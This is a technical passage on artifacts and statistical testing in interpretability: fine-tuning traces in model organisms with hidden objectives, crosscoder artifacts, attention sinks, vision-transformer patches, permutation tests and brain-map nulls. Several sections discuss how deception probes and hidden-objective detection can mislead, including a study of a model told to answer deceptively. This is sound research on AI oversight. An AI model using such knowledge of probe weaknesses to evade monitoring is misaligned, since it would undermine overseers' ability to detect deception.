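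Minder and colleagues then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Other agents could only chat with the models. A second language model, which knew the answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, a description had to identify the general topic to get a 2 and include specific facts to get a higher grade.

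| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences was more than twice as good at finding the broad objective and about 30 times as good at finding details. The 30-fold figure is imprecise because the baseline is only 1%, but the gap is clearly large. Chatting was enough mainly for the guessing-game models, whose replies openly refer to the game.

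### Why the trace is a hard case

The trace also affects what the models predict. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value and left the rest alone. If $P$ is the projection onto $\bar\delta$, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}} .$$

When the direction was replaced in three of the models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the direction was helping there. Predictions of ordinary web text got better in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the direction is a form of overfitting. In Gemma they got slightly worse, but replacing other directions made them worse by about as much.

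Each of those other directions is the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens. These differences are a useful control because they probably lie in a part of the space that the model uses. A random vector would be too weak a control, because later layers may barely use it. The effect, averaged over 64 such differences, was close to zero except in Gemma.

The trace is far above chance, it reflects the training topic, and removing it changes the output. But it is still an artifact if a method's success at finding hidden objectives in model organisms is used to claim that the method will find them in ordinary models. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, and a partial trace of fine-tuning on a somewhat broader domain.

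The likely cause is that every document in a narrow data set shares a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Adding unrelated web text to the training data removes this advantage. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the trace, and after adding 40,000, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. But some relevant tokens remained in one Qwen model at every ratio of web to fine-tuning documents, and a small Llama model that lost its trace also learned the false facts less well.

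The same offset can distort the scores of a probe trained to distinguish a deceptive model organism from the original model. If fine-tuning adds $\bar\delta$ to the activation, every token's score rises by $w \cdot \bar\delta$. The probe could separate the two models perfectly and still give high deception scores to a weather report. Testing both models on weather reports would reveal this.

Later studies complicate the advice to mix in unrelated data. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms with seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks still varied widely in how easily four analysis methods could find them. They were often harder to find when the researchers built them into the model's normal preference training, and usually much harder when a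 fresh model learned them from another model's answers. Otherwise, no training method consistently made quirks the easiest or hardest to find.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, turned the five-token test into a score for how natural a model's activations are. They advise against mixing in chat data by default, and recommend preference training followed by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In 19 of the models from the *Lottery* suite, training on example conversations mixed with chat data lowered the quality of ordinary answers. Quirks were also easier to find with the logit lens in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage from fine-tuning may therefore hide a behaviour as well as expose one, though a correlation across 19 models can't establish the cause. These results don't directly conflict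 with the original experiment, which mixed web text rather than chat data into synthetic documents.

### Concepts that look new to the chat model

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, for example a base model and the chat model made from it. Both share one activation strength $f_j$ for each latent $j$, but each has its own direction $d_j$:

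$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}} .$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has length zero, it is tempting to conclude that chat training introduced the concept. Researchers measured this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

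and counted latents above 0.9 as chat-only. The values formed three neat groups, for base-only, shared and chat-only latents. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the loss function was responsible for much of this pattern.

The original crosscoder limits the number of latents in each sum with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_j f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ to the reconstruction error. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, along the same direction, and $f_j = 1$. For each model, training minimizes $(a-x)^2 + \lambda x$, where $a$ is the concept's true strength and $x$ is the length of the latent's direction. The best length is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the chat direction gets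 length 0.6 and the base direction gets length 0. This complete shrinkage of the base direction gives the latent $\Delta_j = 1$, so it looks chat-only even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

Latent decoupling can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$). A chat-only latent and a separate base-only latent, each with a direction of length 1, also add 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

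To detect both problems, they asked how much of a supposedly chat-only latent could be found in the base model. They computed the multiplier that makes the latent's contribution fit the base activations best,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2 ,$$

and divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that it is equally present in both. They then split the base activation into the part that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses:

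- The error ratio fits the latent to the missed part. A high value indicates complete shrinkage, because the base direction should have supplied that part.
- The reconstruction ratio fits it to the reconstructed part. A high value indicates latent decoupling, because other latents are already supplying the concept.

An L1 crosscoder comparing Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 failed this test.

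A variant called BatchTopK avoids most of the problem. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing length. In the example above, the base direction could keep its length of 0.3, which gives $\Delta_j = 0.85$, outside the chat-only range. A duplicated concept takes up two of the limited places instead of one, which discourages decoupling. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

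To test how the latents affect predictions, the researchers added sets of them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from those of the real chat model. Near the start of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the high-$\Delta_j$ half did no better than the low half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by the two ratios instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half of the BatchTopK latents. Using all latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the difference, but $\Delta_j$ did not identify which of its latents carried it.

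### Latents that a crosscoder misses

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) argues that BatchTopK training has the opposite bias. It favours shared latents because they improve the reconstruction of both models, while a model-specific latent improves only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but generally also produced more false positives.

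In such a dictionary, a latent in the reserved part has length zero for the other model by design, so its length is not evidence that it is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity without the crosscoder. They translated each direction into the other model's activation space with a separately trained linear map, steered both models, and used a language model to judge how similar the effects were.

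Crosscoders have particular difficulty with narrow fine-tuning because it changes little of the total activation. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that even BatchTopK crosscoders fail to find the latents responsible. The paper's crosscoder adds a loss on the difference between the two models, and it found latents that changed the relevant behaviour in 10 model organisms. Without this fix, a researcher could see no chat-only latent for a behaviour and wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing.

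### First tokens and full stops

At each layer of a language model, attention combines information from a token and the tokens before it, using weights that add up to 1. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues reported that much of this weight goes to the first token, whatever that token is, and named the pattern the attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that the pattern persists even in sequences of random tokens. In 2024, other researchers described massive activations, which are values in a few channels (single entries of the activation vector) that can be thousands of times larger than normal. Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks.

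*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise. The researchers put nearly every vocabulary token at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98% produced massive activations there. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text.

The first token can attend only to itself, so attention has the same fixed linear effect on it in every text. This pushes its activation $h$ towards a direction $s$. An early feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, then adds roughly $\lambda (s \cdot h)^2$ to a few channels, where $\lambda$ is very large. An activation twice as far along $s$ therefore gets four times as much added. The large values persist through the middle layers until a late block cancels them. Full stops and newlines can develop the same large values because they attend mostly to themselves in the early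 layers.

Before each attention step, the model rescales the activation to a standard length. The few huge channels then dominate, so different first tokens become nearly the same vector. Many attention heads put their attention weight on this vector by default.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes that attention sinks are a consequence of massive activations. That fits existing models, but Sun and colleagues showed that sinks don't require them. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different ways of rescaling activations:

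| Rescaling | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Also after each block | 520 | 44.7% |
| Also after each block, with only queries and keys rescaled at the input | 92 | 42.0% |
| Bounded function applied to each channel | 153 | 61.0% |

All four models predicted text about equally well. Massive activations therefore depend on a design choice, and models without them still develop sinks another way. Giving each attention head a gate that depends on the current activation removed the sinks and nearly eliminated the massive activations.

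A probe can turn a massive activation into a hot spot. If one channel has the value 3,000 at the first token and the probe's weight on that channel is only 0.01, the channel adds 30 to the token score. This value hardly depends on the text, so neither does the hot spot. The activation may still serve a function in the model. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that sinks may keep token representations from becoming too similar, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that they carry information about the whole input. Neither role would make the first word especially important to the text's meaning.

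### Bright patches in empty sky

Vision transformers split an image into square patches and process them as tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported that about 2% of the patches in the large model DINOv2 had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches were mostly in uniform background areas, yet they stood out in attention maps, which people often read as showing which parts of an image are important to the model's output.

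Simple classifiers trained on these high-norm patches could identify a patch's position in the image only 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for normal patches. But they were much better at recognizing what the whole image showed. For example, they identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy from a single high-norm patch, compared with 17.1% from a normal one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, the high-norm patches disappeared.

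Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of the OpenCLIP model caused the bright patches. By editing such neurons, they could move the patches anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, without changing the image. Moving the patches into an extra blank token cleaned up the maps without retraining. Switching the neurons off instead reduced OpenCLIP's classification accuracy by about 20%. The information in these patches is therefore useful to the model, but a bright patch in the sky is not evidence that the sky there matters.

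*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026), a replication, confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but found exceptions in other models. Some small models also have high-norm patches. In a mid-sized DINOv2 model, a patch could dominate the attention map without having an unusual norm, so filtering by norm would miss it. In one model that reduces resolution in stages, position could be recovered perfectly from the high-norm tokens, the reverse of the original result. Why training produces these patches remains unexplained.

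### Checkerboards

Networks that output images or maps often build them from a smaller grid. One common method, transposed convolution, adds values from each point of the small grid to a square window of the larger one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah explained in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016) why this can produce a checkerboard. If windows are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, every second pixel lies in two windows and the pixels between lie in one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels lie in four windows and others in one.

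The network could learn weights that cancel the imbalance, but it rarely does so completely. The pattern is visible even in untrained networks with random weights. Odena and colleagues removed it by enlarging the grid with simple interpolation and then applying an ordinary convolution. *Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution* (2017) gives starting weights that avoid the pattern in another upsampling method. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) found that interpolation still leaves faint traces in an image's frequency spectrum.

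Saliency maps can have the same problem even if the network outputs only a class label. Many image classifiers shrink their input with convolutions that move several pixels at a time. Computing a gradient through these layers is a transposed convolution, so some pixels get much larger gradients than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the image. *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (2020) describes fixed smoothing layers that prevent the problem in both network outputs and gradients.

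### Signs to look for before testing

A few quick checks can catch many of these patterns before anyone designs a formal test.

1. Position. Average the scores at each position over a few hundred unrelated texts. If the first token is high in recipes, tax advice and football reports alike, the position explains it. It also helps to leave this token out when setting the colour scale, because one extreme value can make the rest of the text look uniformly pale.
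2. Punctuation. Compare the scores of full stops and newlines with those of words in harmless text. A hot spot that stays on the full stop when someone rewrites the sentence probably has little to do with the sentence.
3. Template tokens. Chat models mark the start and end of each message with special tokens. High scores there are suspicious but not always wrong. In the Gemma comparison, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on these tokens, and copying the chat model's activations at these tokens alone closed about as much of the gap as the better half of the latents did.
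4. Borders and grids. Average the maps of many different images. Faces and tumours blur out, while a bright edge or a regular grid remains. Shifting the image by one pixel is another check, because a real feature moves with the image and a checkerboard stays where it is.
5. Vector norm. Plot each score against the length of its activation, then rescale all activations to the same length and compute the scores again. A hot spot that vanishes came from the length. One that survives at the first token still needs the position check, because rescaling turns most first tokens into nearly the same vector and so gives them nearly the same score in every text.

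## Stating the claim and choosing what to randomize

"The probe found the lie" is too vague to test. "The tokens that a fact-checker marked as false score higher than the other tokens in the same response" is testable, because the marked tokens might turn out to score no higher. The first step of any test is to write the claim in a form that could be false, preferably before anyone looks at the heat map. Claims about localized signals are mostly of four kinds:

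- Presence: the activations contain information about the property.
- Location: the information is at these tokens or voxels rather than elsewhere.
- Match: this map resembles that map, such as a map of token scores and a fact-checker's marks.
- Use: the model computes the property at these places, or its output depends on it there.

A probe that predicts deception in new texts gives evidence that a text contains deception, but little evidence of where. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) therefore tests separately whether high-scoring tokens reveal that a concept occurs in a sample and whether they fall inside the regions that people labelled. Individual examples can be misleading about location. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) traced a probe's predictions back to tokens and found that, over all the queries, the scores aligned only weakly with the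 words most characteristic of each relation, even though the high scorers for the relation "crosses" included "Bridge" and "crosses the river".

### Information that a model has but doesn't rely on

Showing that a model uses information present in its activations requires an experiment on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports one involving an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model read a factual statement, with instructions to answer deceptively, and replied "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder split the model's activation at the last prompt token into latents. The researchers ranked the latents by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, then by how much a small change in each one would move the model's answer. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

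They then removed groups of latents and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing latents that were high in both rankings flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only group moved the probe's score about five times as far as removing the shared group did.

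So most of the latents with the largest weights in the probe don't drive the answer. The gap is smaller on held-out data, at 12.2% against 8.5%, so the probe-only latents probably do have some effect. Removing the shared latents also didn't make the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

A probe can also read information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later layer uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Or the information may be too mixed up with everything else to remove cleanly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) suggests this for one part of the model BAGEL, where a probe was informative but removing its direction, or a larger set of directions, had no selective effect.

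### Two lists

A null model keeps some features of the data and destroys others. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* recommends randomizing only the aspect of interest, often which animals were seen together, and holding the rest constant, such as where each animal was. If a null model also destroys something else, a small p-value may be due to that instead.

In genomics, *The Genomic HyperBrowser* tests whether a chemical mark along the genome overlaps with repeated DNA sequences. Its chosen null model keeps the repeats fixed and randomly moves the marked segments, preserving the lengths of the segments and of the gaps between them. A simpler null model that ignores the dependence between neighbouring positions gives lower p-values. Under null models that preserve more of the biological structure, the test doesn't clearly reject the null hypothesis. The observed overlap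 is the same in every test, so the apparent evidence came from the choice of null model.

Known effects belong on the "keeps" list. For a token map, these include high scores at the first token and at full stops. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that failing to account for known effects has affected more than three thousand studies over a decade, some of which presented existing knowledge as discovery.

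| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations; number of each label | Link between labels and activations | Presence: a probe predicts the label better than chance |
| Shifted or rotated maps | Values and smoothness of each map | Alignment of the two maps | Match or location, beyond what smoothness explains |
| Swapped texts | Each text's scores and marks; habits tied to position | Pairing of scores with marks from the same text | Match, beyond what position explains |
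| Random weights | Architecture and input | Everything the model learned | Presence that depends on training |
| Randomized blocks | Embeddings and all other layers | What the chosen layers learned | Those layers add to the information |
| Rotated activations | Lengths of activations and angles between them | Their orientation relative to neurons, a fixed probe and later layers | One particular direction or neuron is special |
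| Partly trained checkpoints | Architecture and earlier training | Whatever later training added | The information arrived late in training |
| Removal of random latents | Number of latents removed | Which latents they are | Use: these latents affect the output more than others do |

Passing an easy null is weak evidence if a harder one applies. Sentiment probes on BERT, an older language model, beat guessing at every layer, but in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from results on randomly reinitialized copies of the model. A spin test randomizes a map's position on the brain's surface.

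Rotating the activations is a useful randomization only if the probe stays fixed, or if the claim concerns individual neurons or how later layers use the activation. If $R$ is a rotation, then $(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h$, so an ordinary linear probe retrained on rotated activations learns the rotated direction and does exactly as well as before. Every surrogate then ties with the real result, and the p-value is 1 however good the probe is.

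### The p-value and its resolution

For any of these nulls, the p-value is again $(1+k)/(B+1)$, where $k$ of the $B$ surrogates match or beat the real value. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain the extra 1 in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value is one more draw from the same distribution as the surrogates, so it is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that at most $k$ surrogates match or beat it is therefore $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

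Many programs have used $k/B$ instead, which rejects the null hypothesis too often. With 20 surrogates and a threshold of 0.05, both $k=0$ and $k=1$ pass, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, when the null is true. The problem is worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations per gene. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 of them get a p-value of exactly zero, which remains zero after any correction for multiple comparisons.

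Going from 20 surrogates to 100 lowers the smallest possible p-value from about 0.048 to 0.0099, which is fine for one test. But a Bonferroni correction over 1,000 tokens lowers the threshold to 0.00005. Reaching that threshold takes at least 19,999 surrogates, which is impractical for checking one heat map if each surrogate requires retraining the network.

### What can change places with what

Shuffling is valid only if the shuffled items are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) note in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that this is a weaker requirement than independence, because exchangeable items can all depend on one another equally. Autocorrelation breaks exchangeability because it makes neighbours more alike than distant items.

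Other influences on the data also violate exchangeability. Suppose deceptive responses tend to be longer than honest ones and long responses score higher. Even if deception itself has no effect, the scores of long and short responses are not exchangeable. The Freedman–Lane procedure corrects for this approximately. The analyst fits a model containing only length, shuffles the residuals, adds the length effect back, and recomputes the test statistic from a model containing both length and deception.

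When the data come in groups, the analyst can shuffle within each group or move whole groups, depending on how the values depend on each other. In data like those behind the deception heat map, the same words follow an honest prompt and a deceptive one. Suppose there are 20 such passages of 200 tokens each, and the question is at which positions the scores differ between prompts. The analyst can swap the two versions of a passage but shouldn't mix scores from different passages, because the passages differ in other ways. Each swap has to move all 200 scores together to keep the autocorrelation. That leaves $2^{20}$ arrangements, just over a million. With only four passages there would be 16, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be 1/16, or 0.0625.

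### Many tokens at once

The same example has 200 positions, so some will look impressive by chance. The maximum-statistic correction handles this with few surrogates:

1. Compute a t statistic for the difference between prompts at every position. This divides the average difference by its uncertainty.
2. Swap the versions at random within each passage, recompute all 200 statistics, and record only the largest.
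3. Repeat 999 times.
4. Compare each real statistic with the 999 maxima, using the formula above.

If position 40 has a t statistic of 4.1 and 12 of the maxima are at least that high, its corrected p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that this works because at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest statistic passes the threshold. There is no need to estimate smoothness separately, because the surrogates are as smooth as the real data. The method is also less strict than Bonferroni when neighbouring scores are nearly identical.

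A threshold based on the maximum across positions needs a statistic that behaves similarly at every position. With raw differences in score, a massive activation at the first token could produce nearly every maximum, making the threshold far too high for the other 199 positions. Dividing each difference by its uncertainty largely avoids this.

### Choosing a peak and testing it on the same data

A circular analysis uses the same data to choose a place and to measure the effect there, so the noise that influenced the choice also counts as evidence for the effect. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using fMRI data from people who looked at objects and judged either whether each was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers picked responsive voxels using all the scanner runs, trained a classifier on the odd runs, and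 tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis did equally well on random numbers.

The classifier never trained on the even runs, but the researchers had already used those runs to choose the voxels. When they chose voxels from independent data instead, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant. Researchers make the same mistake with a probe when they try every layer on the test texts and report the accuracy of the best one.

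A strict correction at the selection stage doesn't prevent the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located the region with a properly corrected comparison of A and D, then compared A with B inside it. The difference between A and B was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels at the edge of the region had been selected partly because of noise that favoured A. The researchers also found at least one circular analysis in 42% of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, though they didn't conclude that the main claims of all those papers were wrong.

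Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, reasoned that noise in both measurements should limit correlations between brain activity and personality to about 0.74, yet many published ones were higher. In 28 of the 53 articles whose methods they could establish, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels. To show how little such a correlation means, Vul and colleagues searched 3,315 stocks for ones that correlated with ten days of temperatures from a weather station in Alaska. The selected stocks had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperatures.

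The usual remedy is to choose the location with half of the data and measure the effect with the other half. The halves must be independent, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues divide the data by whole scanner runs. For tokens, the split should be by text, since odd and even tokens of one text are nearly copies of each other. The maximum-statistic correction also gives a valid p-value for a peak, because it compares the real peak with the peak of each surrogate. But the height of the real peak still overestimates the effect, so reporting the effect's size requires new data.

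### Clusters

Testing tokens one at a time can miss a weak effect that extends over a phrase. Cluster-based permutation tests are more sensitive to such effects. The analyst keeps all positions whose statistic exceeds a preliminary threshold, joins neighbouring ones into clusters, and adds up the statistics in each cluster. The analyst then compares these sums with the largest cluster sum from each surrogate.

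The test doesn't support reporting "a significant effect from token 40 to token 58", as Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) explain in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data*. The p-value applies to the cluster's total. If the real effect covers tokens 40 to 50 and noise keeps the next eight tokens above the threshold, all 19 tokens fall in one cluster with a small p-value. A different preliminary threshold would also move the cluster's edges.

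The null hypothesis is that the two conditions are exchangeable, and it doesn't refer to any position. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* therefore accepts "there is a significant difference between condition A and B" as a conclusion and rejects wording that gives the cluster's position. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, also describes earlier simulations by Sassenhagen and Draschkow in which the estimated start of an effect was too late on average and varied a lot. A cluster is still a reasonable place to look next. To claim that a particular token differs, the analyst needs a test that controls error at each token, such as the maximum-statistic method applied to single positions. Such a test will miss more weak effects.

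### When several explanations fit

Some problems remain even with a suitable null and clean data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failure modes:

1. Estimation error. The result changes with the random seed or the sample of texts, or the analyst didn't correct for multiple comparisons.
2. Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example when one linear direction can't capture the property.
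3. Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. Mismatch between quantity and claim. The analyst measures whether a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

Standard statistical methods handle estimation error, and a well-chosen null catches much of the mismatch. Misspecification shows up as a poor fit, if someone reports the fit. Non-identifiability is harder to address because more data of the same kind doesn't help.

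Even a network with two internal nodes can have several explanations that pass the same test. Suppose the input $X$ is 0 or 1, nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1. A common way to test an explanation of such a network is to set every node outside the explanation to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. $Y$ still equals $X$ whether the explanation contains only $A$, only $B$, or both. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no rule that treats these interchangeable nodes alike can break it.

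Forcing a node to a value it wouldn't otherwise take settles the question. If $X$ is 0 and the experimenter sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only $A$, so the correct explanation must include both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

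The example also shows why failed removals are hard to interpret. Setting $A$ alone to 0 doesn't change the output, even though $A$ can produce it by itself. The low flip rate for the probe-only latents in Gemma might likewise mean that the model doesn't use them, or that other latents carry the same information and are sufficient without them. Replacing the probe-only latents with their values from a statement that gets the opposite answer could help distinguish these explanations.

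## Comparing brain maps with nulls that preserve smoothness

Brain-imaging researchers often want to know whether two maps match, for example whether a gene is most active in the parts of the cortex that respond to a task. They usually correlate the maps across all locations and ask how often unrelated maps would correlate as strongly. Estimating this by shuffling one map gives badly wrong answers when both maps are smooth, for the same reason that shuffling failed in the eight-token example. Several null models now randomize a brain map while keeping it smooth, but they disagree often enough that which one is used can change the result.

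### Why unrelated smooth maps correlate

Suppose maps $y$ and $z$ each have $N$ locations, and both are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i z_i .$$

If the maps are unrelated, $r$ is zero on average, but any particular pair will miss zero by some amount. Let $R_y(i,j)$ be the correlation between the values at locations $i$ and $j$ over many random maps of the same kind as $y$, and define $R_z$ in the same way. The variance of $r$ is then approximately

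$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j R_y(i,j)\,R_z(i,j) .$$

Without autocorrelation, only the $N$ terms with $i=j$ remain. Each equals 1, so the variance is $1/N$. In smooth maps, every pair of nearby locations adds another positive term, and the variance can be many times larger. The effective sample size is the number of independent locations that would give the same variance, which is $1/\mathrm{Var}(r)$. The variance is inflated only if both maps are smooth. If $z$ is pure noise, $R_z(i,j)$ is zero for any two different locations, and the variance is $1/N$ however smooth $y$ is.

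Suppose 200 brain regions form 10 patches of 20, and each map has a single value throughout each patch. Each map then has only 10 independent values, so the correlation $r$ between two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A test that assumes 200 independent regions uses a standard deviation of 0.07, so any correlation beyond ±0.14 counts as significant at the 5% level. Two unrelated maps exceed this threshold about two thirds of the time.

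Simulations give nearly the same figure. NiSpace's *Null map performance* (2026), a benchmark that comes with a toolbox for comparing brain maps, reports that shuffling gives false positive rates of 60% to 70% at realistic smoothness. The effective number of observations is about 10 whether the map has 70 regions or 400, so dividing the brain more finely adds hardly any independent information.

Some of this smoothness is biological, because the properties of brain tissue often change gradually, and some comes from processing. Together, they usually make values similar over tens of millimetres, according to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025). In some maps, processing must account for much of the smoothness. In *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex*, Wagstyl,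 Adler and colleagues (2024) made maps of 20,781 genes from 1,304 tissue samples from the left hemispheres of six donors. They gave each unsampled point the value of the nearest sample and then smoothed the result, so most of the values at the map's about 30,000 points are copies or blends of neighbouring values.

### How each method makes a surrogate

In each method below, the analyst randomizes one map, leaves the other unchanged, and correlates the two. Repeating this about a thousand times gives the null distribution, and the p-value comes from the same formula as before.

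The spin test rotates a map around the brain:

1. Inflate the folded surface of one hemisphere into a sphere, so that each point on the cortex has a place on the sphere.
2. Rotate the sphere by a random angle and carry the values along.
3. Give each original point the value of the rotated point that lands closest to it.
4. Return the values to the folded surface.

The rotation moves the whole pattern at once, so neighbours stay neighbours. But the sphere includes the medial wall, an area on the inner side of each hemisphere with no cortex and usually no data, and a rotation moves this gap onto places where the other map has values. *Spatial null models*, the companion page to a large comparison of these methods, describes several ways of handling the gap. Some versions of the test drop regions that the gap covers completely. Another fills them with the value of the nearest region, so some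 values appear twice and others disappear. Two more ignore the gap and pair all regions one to one, which can separate neighbours. The spin test also doesn't work for deep brain structures, because they aren't part of the cortical surface.

BrainSMASH (short for Brain Surrogate Maps with Autocorrelated Spatial Heterogeneity) avoids the sphere. It uses the variogram $\gamma(d)$, which is half the average squared difference between values a distance $d$ apart. A smooth map has a variogram that starts low and climbs slowly. The software shuffles the map, smooths the shuffled values by various amounts, and fits

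$$\gamma_{\text{original}}(d) \approx a + b\,\gamma_{\text{smoothed}}(d) .$$

BrainSMASH keeps the amount of smoothing that gives the smallest squared error, as *Testing for Network Specificity in Brain‐Behavior Associations Using Ordinal Dominance Curves* (2026) explains. The surrogate is $\sqrt{|b|}\,x + \sqrt{|a|}\,u$, where $x$ is the smoothed map and $u$ is random noise with variance 1. Multiplying a map by $\sqrt{b}$ multiplies its variogram by $b$, and adding noise of variance $a$ raises the variogram by $a$ at every distance, so the surrogate's variogram should be close to the original map's. BrainSMASH needs only the distances between locations, so it also works on volumes.

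Moran spectral randomization takes its name from Moran's $I$, a single number for the smoothness of a whole map:

$$I = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,z_i z_j}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} .$$

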